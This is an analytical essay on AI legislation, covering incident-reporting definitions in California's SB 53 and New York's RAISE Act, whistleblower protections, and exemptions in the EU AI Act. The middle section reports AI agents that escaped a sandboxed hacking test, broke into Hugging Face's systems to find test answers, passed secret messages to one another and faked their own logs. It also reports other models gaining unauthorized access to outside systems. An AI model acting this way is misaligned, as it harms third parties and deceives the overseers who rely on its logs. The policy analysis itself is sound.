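Colorado's 2026 wording covers less than the 2024 wording, but it still reaches the uses where a score most plainly decides who gets an apartment. In the first two rows, the applicant loses more from the change in duties than from the narrower wording. The 2024 law would have required a large landlord to assess whether Cedar's score discriminated before relying on it. The 2026 law requires the landlord to tell applicants about the score and explain refusals, but not to test the score.

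The fourth row would be the hardest to enforce. Suppose a landlord rejects an applicant who scored 41 and says the reason was income. If that is true, the 2026 law probably does not apply, and the landlord does not have to explain the score's role. The applicant has little chance of finding out if the landlord is lying. The landlord's stated reason would have mattered less under the 2024 wording, because a score of 41 was clearly capable of changing the decision.

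Colorado's attorney general could close much of this gap. The 2026 law lets the office write rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions. For example, a rule could presume that a score affected the decision if the landlord saw it before deciding, unless the landlord proves otherwise. The attorney general must write rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 2027, but rules on the influence test are optional. The state will also have few people to check landlords' answers, since the law's 2026–27 budget is $46,190, based on an estimate that the office needs 0.4 of an extra employee.

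### Why business and labor accepted narrower rules

The basic argument for an influence test is that software has some part in almost every decision. Without a test, a law could require an audit because a manager glanced at a ranking and then decided on other grounds. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2020) also objected to regulating hiring algorithms at all, arguing that they often reduce bias and that New York City's bill did nothing about the unconscious bias of human recruiters. An employer that gives a score less weight to avoid an audit also reduces the harm a biased score can do, if it actually follows the new weights.

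Technology companies said that Colorado's 2024 law would be costly and drive businesses away from the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and a member of the working group, said its replacement "strikes a reasonable balance". Adam Burrows of the investment firm Range Ventures called the replacement a massive improvement but wanted the right to correct violations to last longer, because a start-up founded in two years' time might not know which disclosures it had to make.

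Labor and consumer groups accepted less than the 2024 law had promised. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, said that its coalition was "cautiously optimistic" because the bill offered a way to hold developers and businesses accountable. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, another member of the working group, warned legislators that amendments could upset the compromise. By then a court had blocked enforcement of the 2024 law, so the groups were comparing the new bill with a law that might never take effect.

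Rodriguez sponsored both laws and criticized the second more bluntly. He told a Senate committee that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" and only gave people notice that an automated system had made a decision. He said he was unhappy with it and described it as a response to the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation. His description is a little harsh, since the law also gives people a right to correct their data and ask for human review, but he was right that it requires no testing.

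### Texas's test of intent

Texas replaced influence tests with a test of intent. A bill filed in December 2024 resembled Colorado's first law, requiring impact assessments and a duty of care for high-risk systems. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which the governor signed in June 2025, instead bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that unequal results alone do not prove intent. If Cedar's score rejected Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants because of patterns in old eviction records, the act would apply only if the state could show that Cedar or the landlord intended this. Simon argues that the law's remaining provisions are "nearly impossible to prove". An intent test is easier for companies to apply, because they know their own purposes and don't have to measure a score's influence. It also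 avoids the Justice Department's objection that developers must take race into account to prevent bias. But software that learns from past decisions can discriminate without anyone intending it, and Texas's first bill would have required companies to look for such discrimination.

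## Reading the definition of a reportable incident: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a developer that meets every size threshold still has to report an event only if it fits the definition of a "critical safety incident". Earlier drafts in both states covered warning signs as well as disasters, but most of the final definition applies only after serious harm. California had to apply it in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of an OpenAI test and broke into another company's systems.

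### SB 53 in July and September 2025

The table compares two versions of the definition. The first, from the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes the changes Wiener agreed to at that stage. The second is the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

| Event | July 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
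| Breach of a model's weights | Any unauthorized access, change or copying | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | Same |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or loss of property | If it causes death or injury |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Any case outside a test designed to elicit this | Only if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
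| Model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Yes, using thresholds from the developer's own safety protocol | Removed |

The July version applied to all of a covered developer's foundation models, while the enacted one applies only to frontier models. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, traced the condition that stolen weights must cause harm to the amendments of 5 September.

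That condition also affects when developers must report. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Suppose thieves copy a model and sell it, and two years later a buyer uses it in an attack that kills six people. The theft becomes reportable only after the attack, and only if the developer learns that the attackers used its model.

SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies, but only for incidents that meet the same definition. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of a model is not a critical safety incident if it has not yet hurt anyone. So if a developer learned that thieves planned to use its model in an attack next week, this rule would not require it to warn anyone.

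The fifth event in the July version would have given the state the earliest notice, because it required no accident. A developer would have had to report when a model first reached, for example, the level of hacking ability that the developer had defined as dangerous. But a company could have avoided reporting by setting its own thresholds high.

The stated purpose of the reports did not change. Both the July and September analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describe a system for catching potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The enacted text also includes a new finding that timely reports are essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". However, the committee told members about the harm condition.

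As enacted, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents but fines only the large ones for failing to do so. Lab A, the imaginary company with $2 billion in AI spending and no revenue, would have to report an incident but would face no fine under the act if it didn't.

### Casualties and damage

The catastrophe clause depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the casualty and damage thresholds for the whole act. The enacted text defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

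The 8 July text had a figure of 100 people. At a hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener where it had come from. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, later told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number."

The change from 100 to 50 seems to have been made in July, although the Public Press dates it to 5 September, the same day as the harm condition on stolen weights. The amendments in the committee's July analysis already replace 100 with 50, and FastDemocracy shows that the Assembly amended the bill on 17 July, the day after the committee's hearing. Most of the July changes strengthened the bill, so the lower figure was probably not a concession in exchange for the September cuts.

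Lowering the figure widened the definition, but other edits narrowed it. The July text covered damage from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted text covers only damage from a single incident. Suppose an agent working without supervision steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year. Under the July text, this could have counted as one $2 billion scheme. Under the enacted text, a developer could argue that it was 1,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

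The July text also covered models that "assist in a cyberattack". The enacted text covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a hacker used a model to write the code for a $3 billion attack but directed every step, the damage would probably fall outside the definition. The FRONTIER Act would cover some of these cases. Its definition includes help with a "cyber weapon" if that help was not otherwise publicly available, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

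SB 53 now excludes losses in share value. A hack that wiped $5 billion off a company's market value but did little other damage would not meet the $1 billion test.

### The RAISE Act before and after its amendments

The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to report "safety incidents". Its list included a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model, and a loss of human control. An event was reportable if it happened in a way that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the San Francisco Public Press. The casualty threshold for critical harm was then still 100. A spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said the definition would include events that "haven't yet led to harm".

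Under this wording, an incident counted only if it was evidence of future danger. An employee opening a file of model weights by mistake and closing it again would not have been such evidence. If a foreign intelligence service had copied the same file, the developer would have struggled to argue that the risk had not increased. But the developer would still have judged the evidence first, and it could have said that an awkward event did not demonstrate any increase in risk.

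The 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's. The San Francisco Public Press found that the change took 12 lines of copied text. Gounardes said that Hochul's office had insisted on it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that Illinois's SB 315 has the same definition, so a gap in California's wording now affects three state laws.

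New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which is stricter than California's 15 days. But an earlier draft with the same deadline covered many more events, so comparing deadlines alone would make the amended law look as strong as the original.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on its models, one of which was not yet public. The agents got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody was physically hurt, but *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a legislative background paper from the Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between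 9 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. It also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The state considered OpenAI's disclosure voluntary. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

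The table applies five definitions to the incident and to a second case, in which spies copy a frontier model's weights but nobody has been hurt yet. It assumes that each text is in force, that the developers meet its size tests and that all the models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Only SB 53 was actually in force in July 2026.

| Definition | OpenAI–Hugging Face | Stolen weights, no injuries yet |
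|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 | Very likely reportable | Reportable |
| SB 53, enacted | Arguable; the state said no | Not reportable |
| RAISE Act as passed | Probably reportable | Probably reportable |
| RAISE Act as amended | Arguable, as in SB 53 | Not reportable |
| FRONTIER Act | Reportable on a plain reading | Reportable |

Two clauses in the July version of SB 53 could have applied. One covered a loss of control that caused any loss of property, however small. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents imposed a real cost on Hugging Face, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the cost of investigating and repairing a hack is a loss of property. The other clause covered deception, without the condition about catastrophic risk that was added later.

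Under the RAISE Act as passed, whether the incident was reportable would have depended on whether it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Agents that attack an outside company without anyone telling them to are fairly good evidence of that. OpenAI could have replied that agents searching for test answers are far from causing 100 deaths.

The question is simplest under the FRONTIER Act because, in the summary by Rep. Trahan's office, theft of weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents with no mention of harm. OpenAI's best argument would be that it never lost control because it could still have shut the agents down. That seems weak, since the agents had been inside another company's systems for days. Even if the argument succeeded, the bill would separately require large developers to report catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

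### The clause on deception

Three of the four clauses in SB 53's enacted definition require harm that did not occur in the July 2026 incident, so it was reportable only if it fit the clause on deception. That clause applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

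When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the incident in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to finish the task. In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers monitor agents partly by reading their logs, so this is strong evidence of deception. Almost three weeks before the investigation was published, Snow had told legislators that the incident was not reportable.

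KQED reported that the law's exception for tests expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. It covers a test designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and nothing suggests that OpenAI designed it to make the agents mislead their developer. The exception also appears only in the deception clause, so it would not have excused OpenAI from reporting the incident if the agents had injured someone.

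The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do, and that this incident caused limited financial loss. The agents did, however, engage in two of the three kinds of model conduct listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the definition also requires a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in to find test answers does not clearly show such a risk. A regulator could reasonably have decided either way.

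The developer has to decide first whether the clause applies, within 15 days and often before it has finished investigating. Arnold and Llerena object that a company would need the information a report is meant to produce in order to make that decision.

Some descriptions of the law leave out the deception clause. The background paper for the August hearing said SB 53 requires reports of incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Anyone who relied on that summary would have concluded that the Hugging Face incident was plainly not reportable, and would not have asked whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

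The state has other ways to act. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). That claim concerns what OpenAI did before the agents got out, so it does not depend on whether the incident was reportable. SB 53 also allows claims of this type, since a large developer can owe up to $1 million for each failure to comply with its own published safety framework.

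### Whether reports should wait for harm

The main argument for a harm requirement is that it prevents trivial reports. The July version of SB 53 covered any unauthorized access to the weights of any foundation model. If an employee had opened a folder containing a three-year-old model without permission, the company would have had to tell the attorney general. A few dozen such reports from each developer could have made a serious one easy to miss. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

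Harm is also easier to recognize than risk. In the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a paperwork error could cost it $1 million. They were objecting to the narrower definition, so a broader one would have worried them more. A duty to report near misses could penalize companies for testing their models thoroughly, since those that test more will find more problems.

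Arnold and Llerena reply that if the only reportable events involve deaths or enormous losses, the government will learn little that it would not have heard anyway. They want reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model may still have its safeguards at first, but a thief with full control of it can train them away. A warning would be most useful between the theft and the first attack, but a harm requirement delays the report until after the attack.

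Events in the summer of 2026 also support the reply. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The public therefore learned of them because companies chose to disclose them or reporters found out, and no one outside the companies knows how many others there were.

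From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of incident reports. Under the enacted definition, that summary could be empty even after a year like 2026. Readers could not tell whether nothing had gone wrong, nothing had gone wrong badly enough to count, or developers had failed to report. Similarly, the students in New York City could not tell why an employer had posted no audit.

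Drafters can discourage trivial reports without requiring that harm occur first. For theft, they could delete "access" from the July wording, keep the copying of weights, and limit the clause to frontier models, as the enacted text does. The spies would then trigger a report, but the employee who opened an old folder would not. For other events, drafters could use the RAISE Act's original test of increased risk. Arnold and Llerena also suggest a short notice followed by a fuller report, and letting regulators adjust the list of events as they learn which reports are useful. They argue that a broad definition is reasonable when the reporting duty is light. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

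The reply is strongest for theft, because a developer can usually tell whether someone has copied its weights. It is weaker for loss of control and deception. Those terms are vague, and without a further test a company might have to report every time an agent ignored an instruction. Opinion has moved since the incident, however, and even OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

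When a company has no duty to report a near miss, someone who works there may still tell the state. SB 53 protects such people from retaliation, but legislators also narrowed the group it covers in September 2025.

The July text barred large developers from retaliating against any employee who told the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk or broke the act's transparency rules. It also barred them from using a contract or policy to stop outside firms that helped them assess or manage catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, from raising such concerns with the authorities.

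The enacted text protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the developer has violated the act. The table compares the two texts' protections for people who warn about a dangerous model.

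| Person | July 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who tests models for dangerous abilities | Protected | Protected |
| Engineer who runs the company's servers and notices agents leaving a test | Protected | Probably not, unless safety is part of the job |
| Outside tester on a contract | Protected | Not protected |
| Employee of an outside auditor | Protected | Not protected |
| Safety researcher at Lab A, which has no revenue | Not protected | Protected |

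The last row shows an improvement. The July text protected only people connected with large developers, because the committee had added a $100 million revenue test. The enacted law protects safety staff at every frontier developer from retaliation.

The engineer in the second row has some protection under older law. SB 53 leaves in place section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report violations of the law. The enacted text also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so section 1102.5 should protect an engineer who reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires.

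An engineer whose company is following a poor framework may be right that the model is dangerous and still have no violation to report. The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had warned about a similar problem, in which conduct clearly poses a risk but may not break any existing law. The July text of SB 53 would have protected this engineer, but the enacted text probably does not. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing who is eligible for protection. "Illusion" is a little strong, given section 1102.5 and the protection for safety staff, but the people who lost protection include some who could be the first to notice a problem.

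The definition of a covered employee depends on the term "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines twice. In the part on whistleblowers, a breach of model weights counts if it results in death, injury or loss of property, but in the part on reporting, loss of property is not enough. The harm requirement matters less for whistleblowers than for reporting, because the test is whether an employee's job involves the risk of such incidents. A security engineer who guards the weights should qualify before any theft happens, since a theft could lead to deaths. Readers should still check each part of a bill for its own definitions, because they can differ as they do here.

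The Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups opposed any special rules. They argued that existing law protected AI workers, that a separate standard for one industry would cause confusion, and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. Such disagreement is a reason to define the danger carefully, as the phrase "specific and substantial" is meant to do, but it doesn't justify giving a tester on the payroll more protection than a contractor who does the same work and finds the same fault.

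## Listing the exemptions: government, open source, industry and systems already in use

A single exemption can exclude an army or an entire industry from a law, so a reader should list all of a bill's exemptions before judging it. The EU AI Act is a good text to practise on because it has exemptions in its scope article, definitions, annexes and transition rules, and legislators changed several of them in 2026.

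### Making the list

Article 2 sets the act's scope, but searching it for "shall not apply" finds nothing. The current wording, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), uses phrases such as "does not apply", "applies neither" and "may be limited". Elsewhere in the act, an exemption can be an exception inside a definition, the name of a law in an annex, or a date. It is safer to read those parts in full, then search the rest for words like "only if", "except", "unless" and "exclusively".

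For each exemption, the reader should ask what it removes, who first decides that it applies, and who can check that decision. The table answers these questions for six clauses of the act.

| Clause | What it removes | Who decides first | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3), scope | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The agency or its supplier | Courts, if a case reaches them |
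| Article 2(8), scope | Research and testing before a product goes on the market | The developer | Regulators, if they hear of the work |
| Article 2(12), scope | Open-source systems, with large exceptions | Whoever releases the system | Anyone who reads the license |
| Article 3(4), definition of "deployer" | People using AI privately | The user | Hardly anyone |
| Annex I, Section B | AI in machinery, among other products | Legislators | Anyone, because the list is public |
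| Article 111(2), transition | High-risk systems already on the market | The provider | Regulators, from sales records |

In 2026, legislators added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent. It prohibits use only by a "deployer", and the definition of that term excludes anyone acting in a "personal non-professional activity". A teenager who runs a classmate's photo through such an app therefore seems to fall outside the ban on use. The ban still applies to the app's provider, and criminal law may cover the teenager, but someone who reads only the ban would not know that the exception exists.

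### Military, defence and national security

The exclusion for governments grew during the negotiations on the act.

| Text | What it excluded |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes |
| Council draft, November 2021 | Also national security |
| Council position, December 2022 | National security, defence and military purposes |
| Council text for the last trilogue, December 2023 | Systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes; governments keep their national security powers |
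| Final act, 2024 | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the activity |

*The Member States' Wish List*, Henning's article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reproduces the leaked document containing the December 2023 text. Under that wording, a regulator could still have argued that a company selling surveillance software to an intelligence agency had a provider's duties, but the final act excludes the software itself.

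Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and identified some of the governments behind the exclusion of security and defence. In November 2022, the French representative said the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

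The official justification is partly that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, as the Council of the European Union pointed out in its 2021 draft. The Council also argued that public international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force and other military activities. The final act repeats both reasons in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*.

Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the exclusion conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that the national security exception in the EU treaties covers only what governments do themselves, and that EU law applies when a government obliges private companies to help. The act's exclusion covers private companies too, and the court could rule that the treaties override it. Vogiatzoglou also notes that member states have no common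 definition of national security, so some may stretch it to cover border management.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The act does not apply if an intelligence service buys a face recognition system solely to track foreign spies, but it does if the police also use that system to look for burglars. A company that wants to sell to both customers must either comply or build two products, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate product for national security would be profitable. EU data protection law also still applies in many cases, for example when the data first came from a private company.

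Maggiore and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on protests. That overstates the exclusion if the police also use the same system for ordinary crime, but a regulator would first have to discover that use. An agency that claims the exclusion does not have to register the system, and its contracts may be secret.

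### The police

The act does cover the police, but it contains many exceptions for them, some of which do not look like exemptions at all.

The best known exemption concerns live face recognition in public places. The act bans law enforcement from using it except to search for victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes. The Council's trilogue text listed 19 crimes, including arson and trafficking in cultural goods, while the final act lists 16. According to Maggiore and colleagues, several governments had wanted to add dozens more. Police must get a court's authorization, register the system and assess its effects on fundamental rights.

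Other exceptions come from how the act words its bans. Parliament wanted to ban nearly all emotion recognition, but the final ban covers only workplaces and education. Police and border guards can therefore use it, although no clause exempts them. Similarly, the ban on predicting who will commit a crime does not apply if a human oversees the prediction.

The Council of the European Union also deleted three police uses from its 2022 version of the list of high-risk systems: detecting deepfakes, analysing crime data and checking travel documents. Readers can find deletions like these only by comparing the new list with the earlier one, because the new text has nothing to search for.

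The Council justified its changes by citing the "particular specificities" of law enforcement and the need to keep operational data confidential. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing an important tool, and France wanted police to be able to search for violent extremists by visible signs of belief, such as a badge. These needs are real, and a public register entry describing a live investigation would help the investigation's target. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, replied that oversight usually starts only after a violation has occurred. The people affected are often in no position to complain. Prior authorization by a court answers part of this objection, but it applies to live face recognition and not to most other police uses.

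### Federal activity in California's SB 53

The government exemption in California's SB 53 is in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." If the US military used a frontier model to choose targets and a lawful strike killed 80 people, the developer's safety framework would not have to address that risk, even though the deaths exceed the act's threshold of 50.

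This exemption is narrower than the EU's, because it excludes one kind of risk and leaves the model covered for all others. If thieves stole the same model and killed 80 people with it, the developer would have to report the deaths.

The argument for the exclusion is that a US state has little power to regulate federal operations, and a law that tried to could fail in court. But SB 53's duties fall on the developer, a private company. The developer also has to judge whether a federal activity was lawful, perhaps without seeing the classified facts. The exclusion would be harder to apply if a model escaped its operators' control during a lawful mission and people died. The developer could attribute the deaths to the mission even if the state blamed the loss of control.

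### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. According to the European Commission (2025), the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and eight other countries signed it on 5 September 2024.

The treaty's duties apply in full to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For all other companies, each country declares whether it will apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. In a country that chooses other measures, the treaty's specific obligations do not apply to a private employer's use of a hiring tool. Countries also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and the treaty limits its coverage of defence and research.

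The treaty's treatment of private companies was a compromise. Its explanatory report shows an intention to bind both public and private actors. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) cites media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to leave out the private sector. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of national legislators, has always held that the treaty should cover private actors. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly review of the available negotiating documents, concludes that the level of protection fell during the talks. GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, lists the exemptions for private companies and national security among the key compromises.

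According to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, the benefit was wider participation. A treaty that covered every company might have had no American signature. Each government also has to declare its choice, which makes it visible. The national security exemption is harder to defend. Vogiatzoglou points out that the European Convention on Human Rights, the organization's founding treaty on rights, has no such exemption. Countries that belong to that convention remain bound by it when their security services use AI.

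### Open source and research

The EU act's exemption for open-source systems removes very few duties, although it looks broad. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, fall under the act's bans or have transparency duties. Those three groups carry nearly all the duties that the act places on AI systems. An open-source program that ranks job applicants is still high-risk, so the exemption doesn't cover it. An open-source spam filter is exempt, but the act would have required almost nothing of its developer anyway.

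A separate clause on general-purpose models matters more. Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source models from most of the technical documentation required of other developers, on the ground that outsiders can inspect a published model themselves. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This answers the main objection to the clause, which is that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its developer has published the weights. But a model below the 10^25 threshold that turns out to be dangerous is still exempt unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

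The research exemptions are wider. The act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market. The Council added an exclusion for research in its November 2021 draft. The justification is that a university experiment confined to the laboratory harms nobody, and that developers need to test a system before they can show that it meets the rules.

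The second exemption is based on the assumption that danger begins when a product goes on sale. One of the models in the test that led to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was not yet public. If the test had involved only unreleased models, OpenAI could have argued that this exemption covered it. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but OpenAI meant its test to stay in a closed environment, so a regulator would have had to argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents got out.

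### Machinery, medical devices and toys

Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the act's requirements directly. Almost none of the act applies to high-risk AI in products under Section B, which must meet the requirements only when the EU writes them into the law for that sector.

The 2026 Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B through two short edits in the signed text (Council of the EU, 2026). One deletes the first point of Section A, and the other adds a point 21 to Section B. Neither uses a word like "exempt", so a reader has to know what Section B means to see the effect.

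Parliament had wanted to go much further, voting in March 2026 to move every law in Section A. In April, the Council of the European Union warned in a note that this would largely exempt medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". A later Council note (2026) recorded near-unanimous opposition among the governments. After one failed attempt, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) reports that they considered exempting medical devices and toys but decided against it. EDRi says that the machinery exemption followed intense pressure from industry and the German government.

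The case for the change is that machinery makers would otherwise have had to follow two overlapping sets of rules. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, accepted that overlapping rules can be difficult for companies. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, the day the high-risk rules start for other products. If the Commission meets that deadline, machinery will go without such rules for no longer than other products.

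The replacement will still be narrower than the act. The Commission must carry over the requirements for the AI system and for quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list omits the duties of businesses that use high-risk systems. A factory that buys an AI-guided press will therefore have no duty under the act to assign a trained person to oversee it, although workplace safety law may require something similar.

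EDRi objects that machinery law was never designed to deal with bias or the monitoring of workers. The objection is weaker for systems that also have a use listed in Annex III, because the exemption covers only AI that is high-risk as part of a product. If a warehouse robot also scores workers, for example, that function should remain high-risk under Annex III's employment uses.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original act, gave an example of what the wider exemption would have meant. If legislators had moved toys to Section B and a chatbot in a doll had told a child to do something harmful, she argued, nobody could have held the manufacturer accountable until the EU updated its toy safety law.

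Medical devices and toys may still lose some of the act's requirements. A new paragraph, Article 2(13), lets the Commission limit specific duties for Section A products if the sector's own law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must decide which ones by 2 August 2027, and either Parliament or the Council can block its decision within three months. A reader who checked only Annex I would think these products had kept their full duties.

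### The postponed dates

Under the 2024 act, the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first old deadline.

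Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce them. Keeping the original dates would have held companies to duties they had no agreed way to meet. The Commission's original proposal would have let the Commission change the new dates itself, but the final text fixes them.

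EDRi replied that the EU should have supplied the missing guidance and money instead of reopening the law. The EU did cause much of the delay, since the Commission's draft guidelines were late too. But companies still faced an August deadline, so the delay was probably justified for them. It also had a second effect that the stated reasons do not cover.

### Systems already on the market

Grandfathering means exempting systems that are already on the market when a rule starts to apply. Article 111(2) of the act grandfathers high-risk systems. The exemption is worded positively, as a rule that the act "shall apply" to older systems, but "only if" their designs change significantly after the deadline. The 2024 act already had this rule, but the Omnibus moved the deadline and so extended the exemption to every high-risk system that companies launch in the sixteen months between August 2026 and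 December 2027.

The exemption also covers copies sold later. According to Recital 39 of the Council of the EU's text, a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose Birch, the imaginary company that sells software for shortlisting job applicants, launches its tool on 2 November 2027, a month before the deadline. The table compares this with launching it on 2 January 2028.

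| Situation | Launched 2 November 2027 | Launched 2 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Birch sells its first copy | No high-risk duties | All high-risk duties |
| A new customer buys an identical copy in 2032 | No high-risk duties | All high-risk duties |
| A private employer uses the tool | No high-risk duties for the employer | Employer must follow the rules for users |
| A city government uses the tool to hire staff | Must comply by 2 August 2030 | Must comply from the start |
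| Birch significantly changes the design in 2029 | All high-risk duties from then on | Duties continue; may need a new assessment |

An applicant whom the tool rejects in 2032 therefore has less protection if Birch launched two months earlier. The employer is exempt too, because the exemption covers "operators", which includes businesses that use a system. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply in both cases.

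The justification for grandfathering is that companies should not have to redesign or withdraw a product that was lawful when they put it on sale. This rule is familiar for physical goods such as elevators. Manufacturers are not generally expected to rebuild them each time the standards change, and businesses that bought them need to know they can keep using them.

The principle fits software less well. Birch can sell a million more copies of its old tool at almost no cost, whereas an elevator maker has to build each elevator. But companies update software constantly, and one "significant" change in design ends the exemption, so many older tools may lose it within a few years. The act does not define "significant", so Birch would be the first to decide whether retraining its model counted. Birch would also have a reason to leave the tool alone, since a redesign that made its shortlists fairer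 could trigger all the duties it had avoided.

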